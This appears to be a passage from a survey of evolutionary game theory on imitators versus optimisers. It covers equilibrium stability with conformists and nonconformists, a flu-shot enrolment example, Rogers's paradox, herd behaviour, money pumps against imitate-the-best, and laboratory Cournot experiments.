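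Two of the four equilibria break down if one player switches by mistake. With 30 A-players, the imitators are split because the two top earners earn the same. If one more imitator moves to A, the early conformists earn 48.7 and all the other imitators follow, bringing the number of A-players to 36. If one imitator leaves A, the early conformists earn 41.3 and the rest of the imitators leave too.

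With 24 A-players, the imitators all play B, but the early conformists are barely above their threshold. If one of them switches to B by mistake, the number of A-players falls to 23 and the other 14 early conformists follow one after another. Some strict nonconformists then join A, and the population ends up alternating endlessly between 10 and 11 A-players. It also ends up there if everybody starts on B. The same population has two robust equilibria, with 36 and 46 A-players.

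### Populations that never settle

In a second example, Le and colleagues keep the same thresholds but change the payoffs and reduce the number of imitators to 14. Four of these imitators have the payoffs of the tolerant nonconformists, so 13 players share those payoffs. Everybody starts on B. In some runs, the population settles with 23 A-players (the 14 imitators and the 9 tolerant nonconformists), one short of what the early conformists need. In other runs, the number of A-players passes 23.5, for instance because some strict nonconformists who switched to A early are still playing it. The 15 early conformists then switch to A and stay there, and the number of A-players moves between 26 and 27 indefinitely.

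The fluctuation comes from the 13 players with tolerant nonconformists' payoffs. When there are 26 A-players, the highest earner is one of these 13 who plays A and earns 47.3, so imitators and tolerant nonconformists on B want to switch to A. When there are 27, the highest earner is one of the 13 who plays B and earns 45.7, so the imitators and tolerant nonconformists want to play B. At both counts, some of the 13 play A and others play B, because there would be at least 28 A-players if all 13 played A and at most 25 if all 13 played B.

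This population could have settled if its members had revised in a different order. A third example, with 68 players, has no equilibrium, and in a simulation the number of A-players kept moving between 26 and 30. Five conformists with a threshold of 28.5 help to widen the swings. Le and colleagues prove that in any endless fluctuation, the conformists who keep switching all play B when A is least common and all play A when it is most common.

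### When an equilibrium exists, and which ones last

At any equilibrium, if a nonconformist plays A, so do all nonconformists with higher thresholds, and if a conformist plays A, so do all conformists with lower ones. Three numbers therefore describe every candidate equilibrium: how many imitators play A, and the threshold cutoff for playing A in each of the other two groups. Le and colleagues prove that a candidate is an equilibrium exactly when it satisfies two conditions.

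1. The number of A-players lies on the right side of every optimiser's threshold.
2. If any imitator plays A, the best-paid A-player earns at least as much as the best-paid B-player, and if any imitator plays B, the reverse holds. If the imitators are split, the two must earn exactly the same.

The 75-player population has about 1.55 million states, if a state records how many members of each group play A. Only 252 of them can be equilibria, so a computer can immediately find which ones are. The theorem doesn't show whether the population will reach an equilibrium, as the second example illustrates.

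Le and colleagues call an equilibrium stable if, after any one player deviates, nobody else has a reason to switch. When the imitators all play the same action, stability requires little more than a margin of one player at each threshold and a top earner who remains the top earner after the deviation. When the imitators are split, stability requires the two top earners to earn exactly the same with one more A-player and with one fewer. Because payoffs are linear in the number of A-players, this practically requires two of the payoff lines to coincide. Le and colleagues therefore expect a population to settle permanently only where all its imitators play the same action. Fu and Ramazi found much the same for populations made up only of imitators. If the imitators' payoffs differ, almost every equilibrium is unstable except the two in which everyone plays the same action.

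#### Rare mistakes

Le and colleagues also ask which states are stochastically stable when a revising player occasionally picks the wrong action, in populations with one group of conformists, one group of nonconformists and some imitators with each group's payoffs. When the imitators are split between actions, one imitator's mistake can break a tie, after which the others follow without further mistakes. If this leads to an equilibrium in which all imitators agree, leaving it takes at least one more mistake, so the split equilibrium cannot be the more durable of the two. They prove that if every split equilibrium can be left in this way, then either some equilibrium with agreeing imitators is stochastically stable or no equilibrium is. In one of their eight-player examples, no equilibrium is stochastically stable, and the population spends nearly all its time alternating between 4 and 5 A-players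 because a single nonconformist keeps switching actions.

The condition about neighbours matters, as another population of eight shows. Here the best-paid A-player does worse as A becomes more common.

| A-players | Best-paid A-player earns | Best-paid B-player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

When the only two A-players are a nonconformist and an imitator, the best-paid A-player and the best-paid B-player earn the same. If the imitator switches to B by mistake, A looks better and some imitator switches to A. If a second imitator switches to A by mistake, B looks better and one of the two switches back. The only other equilibrium has seven A-players. One mistake is enough to leave it, but reaching it takes at least two. Rare mistakes therefore select the states in which the imitators do not all choose the same action. These states still fail the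 stability test because a different imitator may end up playing A, although the number of A-players always returns to two.

#### When everyone wants to match

When everyone imitates, any failure to settle comes from nonconformists' payoffs, so one might expect a mixture of imitators and optimisers to settle whenever everybody has conformists' payoffs. Hasheminejad and Ramazi (2023), in *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics*, proved this for some networks. Their players meet only their neighbours, and an imitator copies the neighbour who earns most. Earlier work had shown that on any network some order of revisions leads to an equilibrium. They asked whether every order does, provided that each player keeps getting chances to revise.

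The proof for players on a line is based on the number of runs of neighbours who play the same action. A player whose neighbours both do what she does never switches, since an optimiser wants to match them and an imitator sees nothing else to copy. So no new run can start inside an old one, and the number of runs never rises and eventually stops changing. After that, only the borders between runs move. Once a run has grown on one side, it never shrinks on that side, so every border eventually stops.

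Hasheminejad and Ramazi show that a population on a ring could cycle forever only if all the players were imitators, and that all-imitator populations always settle when everyone has conformists' payoffs. They extend the result to stars and to trees whose branching points are at least three steps apart. Their proof does not cover other networks, including the one in the model of Le and colleagues, where all players are neighbours.

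### From a hundred players to a continuum

The fluctuations in these examples span only a few players, which is a large share of a population of 70 but might be a tiny share of a population of 70,000. In 2026, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi studied how the fluctuations change with population size when all three types are present. They keep the proportions of the types fixed as the population grows and assume that each revision is made by a player drawn at random.

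Suppose a share *x* of a very large population is on A. Let *y*(*x*) be the share who would choose A if they revised now. It consists of the nonconformists with thresholds above *x*, the conformists with thresholds below *x*, and all the imitators if the best-paid A-player is ahead. Since revising players are a random sample, the share on A moves towards *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *y*(*x*) − *x*.

The value of *y* jumps when *x* crosses a threshold or a point where the two top earners earn the same. The equation doesn't give a single speed at a jump, so the limiting model permits every speed between the one just below the jump and the one just above it. An equation that permits a set of speeds is called a differential inclusion.

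This model always settles, essentially because *x* is a point moving along a line. To cycle, it would have to pass through the same place in both directions, but its direction depends only on where it is. Imitators leave one gap in this argument, because the highest earner depends on who is playing A as well as on how many are. If nobody from the best-paid group plays A, imitators can't copy that group's success. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi close the gap by showing that after a finite time the top earners on both sides are the ones that the simple equation assumes.

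A theorem by Roth and Sandholm connects the limiting model to finite populations. It implies that, as the population grows, the share of long-run time spent close to states that the limiting model can keep returning to approaches one. Because the limiting model always settles, those states are its equilibria. The fluctuations in the share of A-players therefore shrink to zero, with probability one, as the population grows.

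#### Where the imitators are split

The jumps also determine which equilibria are stable. If *y* drops from above *x* to below it, the equilibrium is stable, because the population moves up toward it from below and down toward it from above. This happens at nonconformists' thresholds. If *y* jumps from below *x* to above it, the equilibrium is a tipping point, and the population moves away from it on either side. Equilibria at conformists' thresholds are always tipping points.

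A state where the best-paid A-player and the best-paid B-player earn the same can be stable or a tipping point. In Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's earlier example of imitators with six payoff types, the stable shares of A-players are zero, 51 per cent and 100 per cent, and the tipping points are at 1.8 and 65.6 per cent. The 51 per cent state is stable even though the imitators are split, because the best-paid A-player's earnings fall relative to the best-paid B-player's as A spreads, as in the population of eight.

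Because the two tests of stability differ, this result is compatible with the finding of Le and colleagues that split states are hardly ever stable. A state fails their test if one player's slip makes anyone else switch. The large-population test requires only that the share of players choosing A return to its earlier level after a disturbance, regardless of which players choose it.

For the same reason, populations with all three types have continua of equilibria. When the imitators are split, the total share of A-players is fixed but its division among the groups can vary, and Aghaeeyan and Ramazi count every division as an equilibrium. A real population may reach only some of them. All imitators favor the same strategy at any given time, so random revision should even out the shares of A-players across the imitators' payoff types. The model with imitators alone assumes such even shares,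 so each of its split equilibria is a single point.

### Enrolling for a flu shot

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi apply this to the flu-shot community from the first section, which is 69 per cent imitators, 19 per cent nonconformists and 12 per cent conformists. Its members can enrol, cancel and enrol again, and one person at a time can revise their choice when they get an appointment reminder. The nonconformists' thresholds are 60.5 per cent for 11 per cent of the community, 31.8 per cent for 5 per cent and 28.6 per cent for 3 per cent. The conformists enrol once 28.1 per cent of the community have done so.

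The highest earner is someone who has enrolled when enrolment is below 28.6 per cent, and someone who has not when it is above. Just below that point, everybody would enrol if reminded, but just above it only 28 per cent would, so enrolment stays at 28.6 per cent. The conformists and the first two groups of nonconformists supply 28 points of this. The other 0.6 comes from the imitators and the last group of nonconformists, who together are 72 per cent of the community. In a city of 100,000 people, about 570 of those 72,000 would be enrolled, and it could be any 570.

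The example also shows how much imitators can lose by copying. A quarter of the community are imitators with the payoffs of the keenest nonconformists. Nearly all of them stay unenrolled and get a payoff of −0.59, although enrolling would give them 0.63.

A community of 100 cannot have exactly 28.6 per cent enrolled. With 28 people enrolled, the conformists want to cancel because enrolment is just short of their threshold, and with 29, the last group of nonconformists wants to cancel. No state is an equilibrium, and the same is true with 200 or 400 people. But one person's decision moves enrolment by one percentage point in a community of 100 and by a quarter of a point in one of 400. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi simulated all three sizes, starting with nobody enrolled, and the swings narrowed each time the community doubled.

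Fluctuations can also disappear as the population grows. In their 2023 paper on populations without imitators, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi simulated populations of 30 to 3,840 in which 40 per cent are nonconformists with a threshold of 88.5 per cent and 10 per cent are conformists with a threshold of 89 per cent. In a population of 30, 60 or 120, one more A-player can lift the share of A-players past both thresholds. The conformists then join, the nonconformists leave and the process starts again. Under the model's rules, once the population reaches 240, the nonconformists stop the rise before it reaches the conformists' threshold, and the population settles.

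So the finite and limiting results agree. Even a large finite population may fluctuate forever, but when the population is large enough, the share playing A stays close to an equilibrium nearly all the time. The theorem does not give a sufficient population size, which depends on how close together the thresholds are, as the last example shows.

### What the limit assumes

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi conclude that large swings in real enrolment data would probably come from outside events, such as a new outbreak or a vaccine shortage, rather than from social learning alone. They also suggest that such swings would mean that payoffs are not linear. This second suggestion is doubtful for imitators, because the paper's theorem for populations made up only of imitators shows that fluctuations vanish for any polynomial payoffs, including curved ones.

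Both conclusions assume a well-mixed population, in which every imitator can see the highest payoff in the community, however large the community is. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi leave populations with a network structure to future work.

A further technical condition is that no group's payoff line for A coincides with another group's line for B. If two such lines coincided and were the highest over some range, the imitators would have no reason to prefer either action there, and the share of them playing A could drift for ever, even in the limit.

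The assumption that people revise one at a time matters most in the flu-shot example. Suppose the clinic sends every reminder on the same morning and everyone follows the same rules as before.

1. Nobody has enrolled, so only the nonconformists enrol, which makes 19 per cent.
2. They are now the best paid, and all the imitators copy them. Enrolment rises to 88 per cent.
3. The nonconformists cancel and the conformists enrol. The imitators stay, because the only people who had not enrolled were conformists, who earned less. Enrolment is 81 per cent.
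4. The nonconformists who cancelled are now the best paid, so the imitators cancel too, which leaves 12 per cent.
5. The conformists cancel and the nonconformists enrol again, and enrolment is back at 19 per cent.

The cycle then repeats, with swings of 76 percentage points, in a community of any size.

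## Whether imitators last alongside optimisers

Most of the models so far fix the share of imitators in advance. Over a longer period that share can change, because people can give up a way of choosing that serves them badly. Imitators need not lose out to players who always look for a best response. In Schipper's market, they gained by holding on to a large output. John Conlisk gave a more general reason why imitators can last in *Costly Optimizers versus Cheap Imitators* (1980). Finding the best choice takes time and money, while copying takes almost none of either, so both kinds of player can persist.

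### What optimising costs

Suppose a town has many bakers, and every week the best number of trays to bake goes up or down by one at random. A baker who is *d* trays off loses *d*². An optimiser pays 4 a week to find out the best number. An imitator pays nothing and bakes as many trays as a randomly chosen baker did last week.

If the baker she copied was an optimiser, the imitator's number is one week old and she loses 1. If he was another imitator, it is older. The expected loss from a number that is *k* weeks old is *k*, so an imitator's average loss equals the average age of her information, which is 1/*q* weeks when a share *q* of the bakers optimise. When half the bakers optimise, imitators lose only 2, and more bakers will start to copy. When a tenth optimise, imitators lose 10, and some will go back to finding out for themselves. The shares balance when a quarter of the bakers optimise,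 where both kinds lose 4.

Imitators can last alongside optimisers because they use information that optimisers produce. The share of each type depends on how much that information costs and how quickly it goes out of date. If optimising costs 2 instead of 4, half the bakers optimise. If it still costs 4 but the best number of trays changes by two each week, all of them do.

Sethi and Franke (1995), in *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure*, found the same pattern in a model of a whole economy, where each producer wants to produce more when others do. Their naive producers forecast from past experience at no cost, rather than copying a neighbour, while sophisticated producers pay for forecasts that are right on average. Sophisticated producers become more common when optimising costs little or conditions vary a lot, but naive ones generally persist. When more producers are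 sophisticated, total output varies more and each change fades sooner, presumably because they react to news at once while naive producers base their output on past levels.

### Rogers's paradox

At the bakers' balance everyone loses 4, the same as if nobody copied, so copying has not made the town as a whole better off. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) made this point about the evolution of human culture. Many scholars believed that if natural selection produced the ability to learn from others, that ability must have made people better adapted. Rogers tested this argument on an imaginary species, the snerdwump.

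Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each with one right behaviour. The right behaviour yields *w* + *b* and the wrong one *w* − *b*. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps are learners, who always find the right behaviour but use up a fraction *c* of the benefit in doing so, so they get *w* + *b*(1 − *c*). The others copy a random member of the previous generation.

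Let *p* be the share of copiers. A copied behaviour goes back to a learner τ generations ago with probability *p*^(τ−1)(1 − *p*). It is worth *b* if nothing has disturbed the environment since, which has probability (1 − *u*)^τ, and nothing on average otherwise. Adding up over all τ gives a copier's payoff:

*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)/(1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

Rogers graphed the two payoffs against the share of copiers. The learners' payoff is a flat line, since it doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The copiers' payoff is a curve that starts above the line and falls below it. The table gives some points on his graph, for which he set *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8.

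| Share of copiers | A copier earns | A learner earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 25% | 1.158 | 1.100 | 1.114 |
| 50% | 1.111 | 1.100 | 1.106 |
| 56% | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 75% | 1.059 | 1.100 | 1.069 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.100 | 1.000 |

The first copier does well because nearly everyone she could copy has just studied the environment. As copying spreads, more of the behaviour available to copy is out of date. Selection favours whichever kind earns more, so the share of copiers rises until they earn no more than learners, at 56 per cent. The population's average payoff peaks earlier, when a little over a quarter are copiers, because copiers still earn more than learners at that point. At 56 per cent, the average is the same as it was with no copiers.

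The conclusion doesn't depend on these rather extreme numbers. If the environment changes only once in ten generations and learning uses up a fifth of the benefit, the balance is again at 56 per cent. Rogers notes that any curve that falls from above the line to below it leads to the same result, whomever the copiers copy. With the numbers in the table, learners at the balance are always right and copiers are right only 55 per cent of the time, so about a quarter of the population is doing the wrong thing. Copiers still do as well as learners because the effort they save exactly makes up for their mistakes.

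#### Copying selectively

Rogers concluded that if human culture is useful, the reason must be something his model leaves out. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed one possible reason in *Critical Social Learning*. Their critical learner copies first and works the problem out for herself only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

The Stanford course notes *Does Culture Evolve?* give a numerical example. A player working alone finds a working solution half the time and loses 0.2 of her payoff to the effort, so she earns 0.3 on average. Copying reduces her payoff by only 0.02, and it succeeds nine times in ten if the person copied has a working solution. A lone critical learner among players who work alone earns about 0.60. If everyone is a critical learner, each earns about 0.85, and 91 per cent of the population has a working solution. The payoff rises with the number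 of critical learners because each of them tries to find a solution herself when copying fails, so fewer failures are passed on.

Imitation works only if the copier can recognise failure in time. A commuter knows within the hour whether the route she copied was slow, but someone who copies a neighbour's pension plan may not find out for thirty years whether it was a bad choice.

Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, studied how players' locations affect the success of copying. They describe copiers as information scroungers. When players learn only from those near them, copiers do best along the borders with groups of learners, where they can get fresh information without learning it themselves. Deep inside a group of copiers, there is little worth copying. In Rogers's model, by contrast, every copier draws on the same pool of information.

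#### Letting the copying rules compete

The benefit of copying may also depend on whom one copies. *Group level effects of social versus individual learning* (Jost and Li, 2013) simulates a thousand buyers and a thousand sellers who meet in random pairs. The buyer makes an offer and the seller makes a demand, both whole numbers up to 50. If the offer at least matches the demand, the seller gets her demand and the buyer gets 50 minus the offer. Any price is an equilibrium, and 25 splits the gains evenly. Successful players have more offspring of their own kind in the next generation.

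When the buyers were all learners and half the sellers started as imitators who copied their highest-paid neighbour, the price settled at 27, in the sellers' favour. The imitators' share of the sellers rose from 50 to 88 per cent in 60 generations, fell to 43 per cent by generation 100 and 22 per cent by generation 140, and reached 100 per cent around generation 170. Jost and Li attribute the takeover to chance. The price had settled after about 80 generations, and imitators and learners then earned the same, so the share could drift. When imitators instead copied the player with the most successful deals, learners stayed in the majority.

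This is weaker evidence against Rogers than it seems. The sellers gained what the buyers lost, so the whole population of two thousand was no better off. The rules of the game also stayed the same throughout, and a population of only imitators would be badly placed if they changed.

Jost and Li also ran tournaments between ten copying rules. Copying the highest-paid neighbour came first, and copying the highest-paid of several random players second. Rules for copying somebody merely above average came last. When imitators processed what they copied instead of using it directly, copying the highest-paid neighbour still came first, but the order of the other rules changed and the differences between rules shrank.

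Fitness decides which rule wins in these tournaments. Chavalarias (2006), in *Metamimetic Games*, objects that people choose among copying rules far faster than natural selection does, and by standards they pick up from others. In his framework, a rule for copying actions is also a rule for copying rules. Someone who copies the highest earner will become a conformist if the highest earner she sees is one. A conformist surrounded by people who copy the highest earner will adopt their rule because it is the most common. The players' own interactions therefore determine the mix of rules, without an outside measure of success.

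### Herds of optimisers

Copying can also waste information when it is free and every player optimises. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) shows this with players who choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

In his best-known example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours A, but each person also has a private tip. The tips are all equally reliable, and ninety-nine of them favour B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out that the first had a tip for A. It cancels her own tip for B, so she follows general opinion and chooses A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, since she would have chosen A whatever her tip. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All hundred eat at A, even though their combined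 tips strongly favour B.

Banerjee's full model has a very large number of options, only one of which pays. Each person gets a tip with probability α, and a tip is right with probability β. People without a tip follow somebody who seems to have had one. Once two people have chosen the same option, later arrivals join them even if their own tips point elsewhere, unless an earlier person has already chosen what the tip recommends. The probability that nobody in an endless queue ever picks the right option is

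(1 − α)(1 − β)/(1 − α(1 − β)).

If half the people get tips and 60 per cent of the tips are right, this is one quarter. In a queue of a thousand, about 300 people would have had the right answer but not revealed it, because they joined the crowd.

The diners and the snerdwumps impose the same kind of loss on others. Someone who acts on her own information helps everyone who can see her choice, but she isn't rewarded for that, so too few people do it. If the first fifty people in the queue had to choose without seeing what others chose, about fifteen would pick the right option and the rest would be spread across many wrong ones, so everyone behind them could see which option was right.

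### Can an optimiser exploit an imitator?

Imitators might still die out if a clever opponent could keep exploiting them. In monkey chess, White won by planning around Black's copying. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) asked how much an opponent can exploit an imitator in a repeated game between two players with the same actions and payoffs. They asked because people in an experiment had beaten every programmed opponent except one that used imitate-the-best.

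With two players, imitate-the-best means that the imitator switches to the opponent's last action if she earned strictly more than he did, and otherwise repeats his own. The opponent is as dangerous as possible, in that she knows his rule and first action, never errs, has unlimited patience and cares only about how far her total payoff exceeds his. Duersch and colleagues call the imitator subject to a money pump if she can make this lead grow without limit.

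They proved that she can do this if and only if the game contains a generalised rock-paper-scissors structure, which is a set of actions where each action loses to another in the set. An action loses to another if it earns less when the two meet.

1. The opponent never needs to fall behind. If she earns less than the imitator in some round, he won't copy her, so she could have played his action instead, drawn level and left the future unchanged.
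2. Whenever she does get ahead, he copies her. To get ahead again she has to beat her own last winning action.
3. There are finitely many actions, so she can do this forever only by going round a loop of actions in which each beats the one before.

In rock-paper-scissors, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Imitator plays | Opponent plays | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 1 |
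| 2 | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | scissors | rock | 1 |
| 4 | rock | paper | 1 |

A game with only two actions can't contain such a loop, because if the first beats the second, the second doesn't beat the first. Imitators are therefore safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. In chicken, if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. Against an imitator who starts by swerving, an opponent can drive straight once and get 3 ahead. The imitator then drives straight too, and if she keeps doing the same, both get 0 in every later round. If she cared about her own payoff, she would swerve every time, and both would earn 3 a round.

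Duersch and colleagues found no money pump in many of the standard games of economics, including markets with two firms, contributions to a public good and bargaining over a pie. In some of them, including a two-firm market with linear demand, the opponent's total lead can never exceed the most she could win in one round. Their result limits the gap between the players but doesn't guarantee the imitator a good payoff. Two drivers who crash into each other every day, for example, both do badly even though neither gets ahead.

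#### Ties and noise

The result depends on the imitator keeping its own action when it ties. Suppose an imitator and its opponent run shops that sell the same good, the cheaper shop gets all the customers, and both start by charging what the good costs them. If the opponent raises its price, it sells nothing, so neither shop makes a profit and they tie. If the imitator copied on ties, it would raise its price too. The opponent could then undercut it a little at a time, winning every round until both were back at cost, and start again.

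Tsakas (2014) showed in *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs* that small random changes in payoffs can have a similar effect. His example has three actions. When H meets L, H earns 1 and L earns −1. In every other case both players earn 0. Without noise, the opponent can get 2 ahead by playing H against an imitator who plays L. The imitator then copies H, which no action beats, so the opponent can't extend the lead.

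Now suppose random changes of size δ affect the payoffs, and players learn these changes only after choosing. A third of the time, M earns slightly more than H, and two thirds of the time, L earns slightly more than M. The opponent can then lead the imitator back to L.

1. She plays M against his H until M happens to come out ahead and he copies it. This takes three rounds on average.
2. She plays L against his M until he copies that, which takes one and a half rounds on average.
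3. She plays H against his L and wins 2.

Her small gains and losses in the first two steps cancel on average, so she gains 2 every five and a half rounds for as long as the game lasts. This is true for any δ, even a thousandth of a penny. Tsakas proved that a money pump exists in a noisy game exactly when there is a loop like this one, in which the imitator has some chance of taking each step and the opponent gains on average over the whole loop.

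The example works because M ties with both other actions, so the slightest noise decides which player appears to do better. If different actions never tied, noise smaller than every payoff gap would not change the imitator's choices, and he would stay safe. Duersch and colleagues' guarantee is fragile in games where ties are common, including any game where several actions can earn zero.

#### Teaching a learner

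A patient opponent can also manipulate players who are not imitators. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, considered rules more sophisticated than imitation. They use a player's own payoffs and everybody's past actions, but not the other players' payoffs, and they lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game if all players follow them. In his example, Rowena chooses between *b* and *c*, and Colin between *a* and *b*. The table gives Rowena's payoff first.

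| | Colin plays *a* | Colin plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays *b* | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena plays *c* | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Action *b* is always better for Rowena, so if both follow such a rule, they both end up playing *b* and earn 13 each. But in another game, Colin's payoffs are the same and *c* is always better for Rowena. If she behaves as she would in that game, Colin can't tell which of the two they are playing. His rule leads him to *a*, and Rowena earns 15 while he earns 7.

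Schipper proved that players would not want to keep using any learning rule of this kind against each other, because one of them could always do better by teaching instead of learning. On average over all games, the teacher can secure at least what she would earn by committing to an action first and letting the learner respond. A player who drops imitation for a cleverer rule may therefore become easier to exploit. In many two-player games, an imitator copies any action that puts his opponent ahead, while a learner of this kind does not.

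#### From two players to many

The safety of imitation in two-player games does not automatically extend to three-player games. Duersch and colleagues give the example of three firms that each have a cost of 10 per unit and face a price of 100 minus total output. Two clever firms cooperate against the third, which is an imitator.

| Round | Imitator produces | Clever firms produce | Imitator earns | Clever firms earn |
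|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0 | 22.5 and 22.5 | 0 | 1,012.5 each |
| Even | 22.5 | 0 and 68 | −11.25 | 0 and −34 |

In even rounds, one clever firm produces enough to push the price just below cost, while the other produces nothing and so does best. The imitator copies the idle firm and produces nothing in the next round, when the clever firms share the market. It then copies their output in the following even round, when the price again falls below cost. The clever firms take turns pushing the price down.

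The clever firms' lead over the imitator grows forever, but each earns only about 498 a round. If they both produced 15 while the imitator was at 0, it would copy them, and all three firms could stay at the cartel output and earn 675 each. The clever firms exploit the imitator only if they care more about beating it than about their own profits.

In a large population, optimisers can exploit imitators without cooperating with each other. Suppose a thousand people play rock-paper-scissors in random pairs. 900 of them follow imitate-the-best, and the other 100 are optimisers who know this. The imitators always act alike, so when they play rock, the optimisers play paper and earn about 0.9 each, while the imitators lose about 0.1 each. The imitators then copy paper, and the optimisers move to scissors. The gap stays at 1 per round, so copying survives only if it saves the imitators at least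 that much effort. Proportional imitators would be harder to exploit, because only some of them switch at a time and they rarely all do the same thing.

Steering a crowd is harder than outguessing it. Rowena can teach Colin because he has nobody else to respond to. If he were responding to the action shares among a thousand players, her stubbornness would hardly change what he saw. She could still lead a crowd that follows imitate-the-best if she earned the most, because everyone would then copy her, but under proportional imitation only about one other player looks at her each round.

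### When conditions keep changing

Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe (2004), in *Imitators and Optimizers in a Changing Environment*, put one imitator and one optimiser in a market like Schipper's, except that demand and costs change every round. The two firms follow the same rules as Schipper's, but only the optimiser takes the current demand and costs into account. Neither firm pays to use its rule.

They found that the optimiser earns more in the long run if shocks are large or interaction is weak. They measure interaction by ρ, the amount by which the optimiser cuts its output for each extra unit its rival produces. The strength of demand, θ, is the highest price anyone would pay minus the cost of the first unit. Their condition is that any two neighbouring values of θ differ by more than 2ρ times the largest value. For example, if θ has two possible values and one is twice the other, ρ has to be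 below one quarter.

If ρ were zero, each firm would have a market to itself, so the optimiser would always produce the right amount and the imitator would produce the amount that was right one round earlier. When ρ is larger, the imitator gains something from its lag, as Schipper's imitators did.

A market with ρ = 0.2 shows both effects. The price is θ minus 0.2 times total output, and producing *q* costs a firm 0.3*q*². If θ alternates between 12 and 6, the condition holds. The optimiser settles on producing 10 when θ is 12 and 5 when θ is 6. The imitator is always one round behind, so it produces 5 when θ is 12 and 10 when θ is 6.

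| Demand | Optimiser produces | Imitator produces | Optimiser earns | Imitator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 12 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 37.5 |
| θ = 6 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |

Now let θ alternate between 12 and 11, so that the condition fails. Once the imitator has copied an output of 10 in a good round, it keeps producing 10. In good rounds both produce 10 and earn 50. In bad rounds the optimiser cuts its output to 9 and earns 40.5, while the imitator earns 42. With small shocks, the imitator again earns more on average than the optimiser.

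The condition guarantees that the optimiser wins, but Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe did not prove that it is necessary. Their optimiser also has a large advantage, since it sees current demand while the imitator sees only the previous round's results. They report that simulations by Rhode and Stegeman (2001) gave the opposite result for a different rival, an "econometrician" who estimated the payoff function from all past observations. Conditions in those simulations changed only occasionally, and the larger the changes, the better it was to be the imitator. An estimate based on a long history continues to reflect conditions that no longer hold, while the imitator uses only the last round. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe doubt that such an econometrician makes sense when payoffs change.

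Their theorem covers two firms, but its logic suggests that imitators are more vulnerable to change in large markets. In the stable market with 300 firms, imitators earned only 0.0003 more than optimisers. A firm in that market loses about 0.005 if its output is 0.1 away from the price, so even small swings in demand would cost imitators more than their commitment earns them, if the optimisers can see the swings in time.

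## Laboratory experiments on imitation

If firms copy their most profitable rival, a market should move towards the competitive outcome, as Vega-Redondo proved. If they best-respond, it should settle at the Cournot outcome, where output is lower and profits are higher. Economists can therefore learn how people choose by putting students in charge of the firms, paying them according to their profits and recording what they produce.

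### Rivals' profits or market data

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) set up markets of four firms with a price of 100 minus total output and a cost of 1 per unit. Total output would be 49.5 in a cartel, 79.2 at the Cournot outcome and 99 at the competitive outcome. Each of the 120 students stayed in the same group for 40 rounds. In any round, a firm had only a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change its output, because best responders who all revise at once would overshoot.

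The experiment had five versions, with six groups in each, that differed in what the students knew. In the table, "market data" means a plain description of demand and costs, plus a calculator that showed the most profitable reply to any output by the rivals.

| What students knew | Average total output in the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Market data and the rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Market data and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
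| Only their own output and profit | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and that conditions were constant and the same for all firms | 96.4 |
| Each rival's output and profit, but nothing about the market | 138.9 |

The top two rows differ only in whether students could see how each rival was doing. Seeing this raised output from about a sixth of the way between the Cournot and competitive levels to almost two thirds. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. Market data had the opposite effect, with lower output in the second row than in the fourth.

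Huck and colleagues estimated how far a student moved each round towards three targets: her best response, the average output of her rivals and the output of the most profitable firm. Suppose a firm produces 20 and its rivals produce 22, 24 and 26. Its best response is 13.5, the rivals' average is 24 and the most profitable firm is the one producing 26. With market data and rivals' profits, the estimates imply a pull of 2.4 units down towards the best response, 1.4 up towards the average and 0.7 up towards the top earner, so the pulls nearly cancel. Students in the fourth row could not work out a best response, and the other two pulls add up to 3.7 units upwards. (Students also tended to raise output a little whatever the targets were.)

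The last row doesn't fit any theory of imitation. When total output is above 100, the price is zero and the firm that produces least loses least, so imitators should cut their output. But these students lost money in nearly every round. Huck and colleagues suspect that the students didn't understand the situation. The stakes were also low. A firm producing 35 units at a price of zero lost the equivalent of 7 pfennigs a round, which a fixed payment more than covered.

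One student can change the outcome of a four-person market. In a group that Huck and colleagues left out of the fourth row of their table, one student produced 99 or 100 units in 18 of the last 20 rounds, and two others gave up and produced nothing. No group managed to collude, and the price was above the cartel level in only 12 of the 1,200 market rounds.

Later experiments support the main result. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?*, again found that firms competed more when they saw each rival's actions and profits than when they saw only averages. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, tested three kinds of feedback in three-firm markets, each meant to encourage a different rule. Copying the successful firm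 should lead to the competitive outcome, responding to beliefs about rivals should lead to the Cournot outcome, and following the firm that sets the best example for the group should lead to collusion. The results largely matched these predictions.

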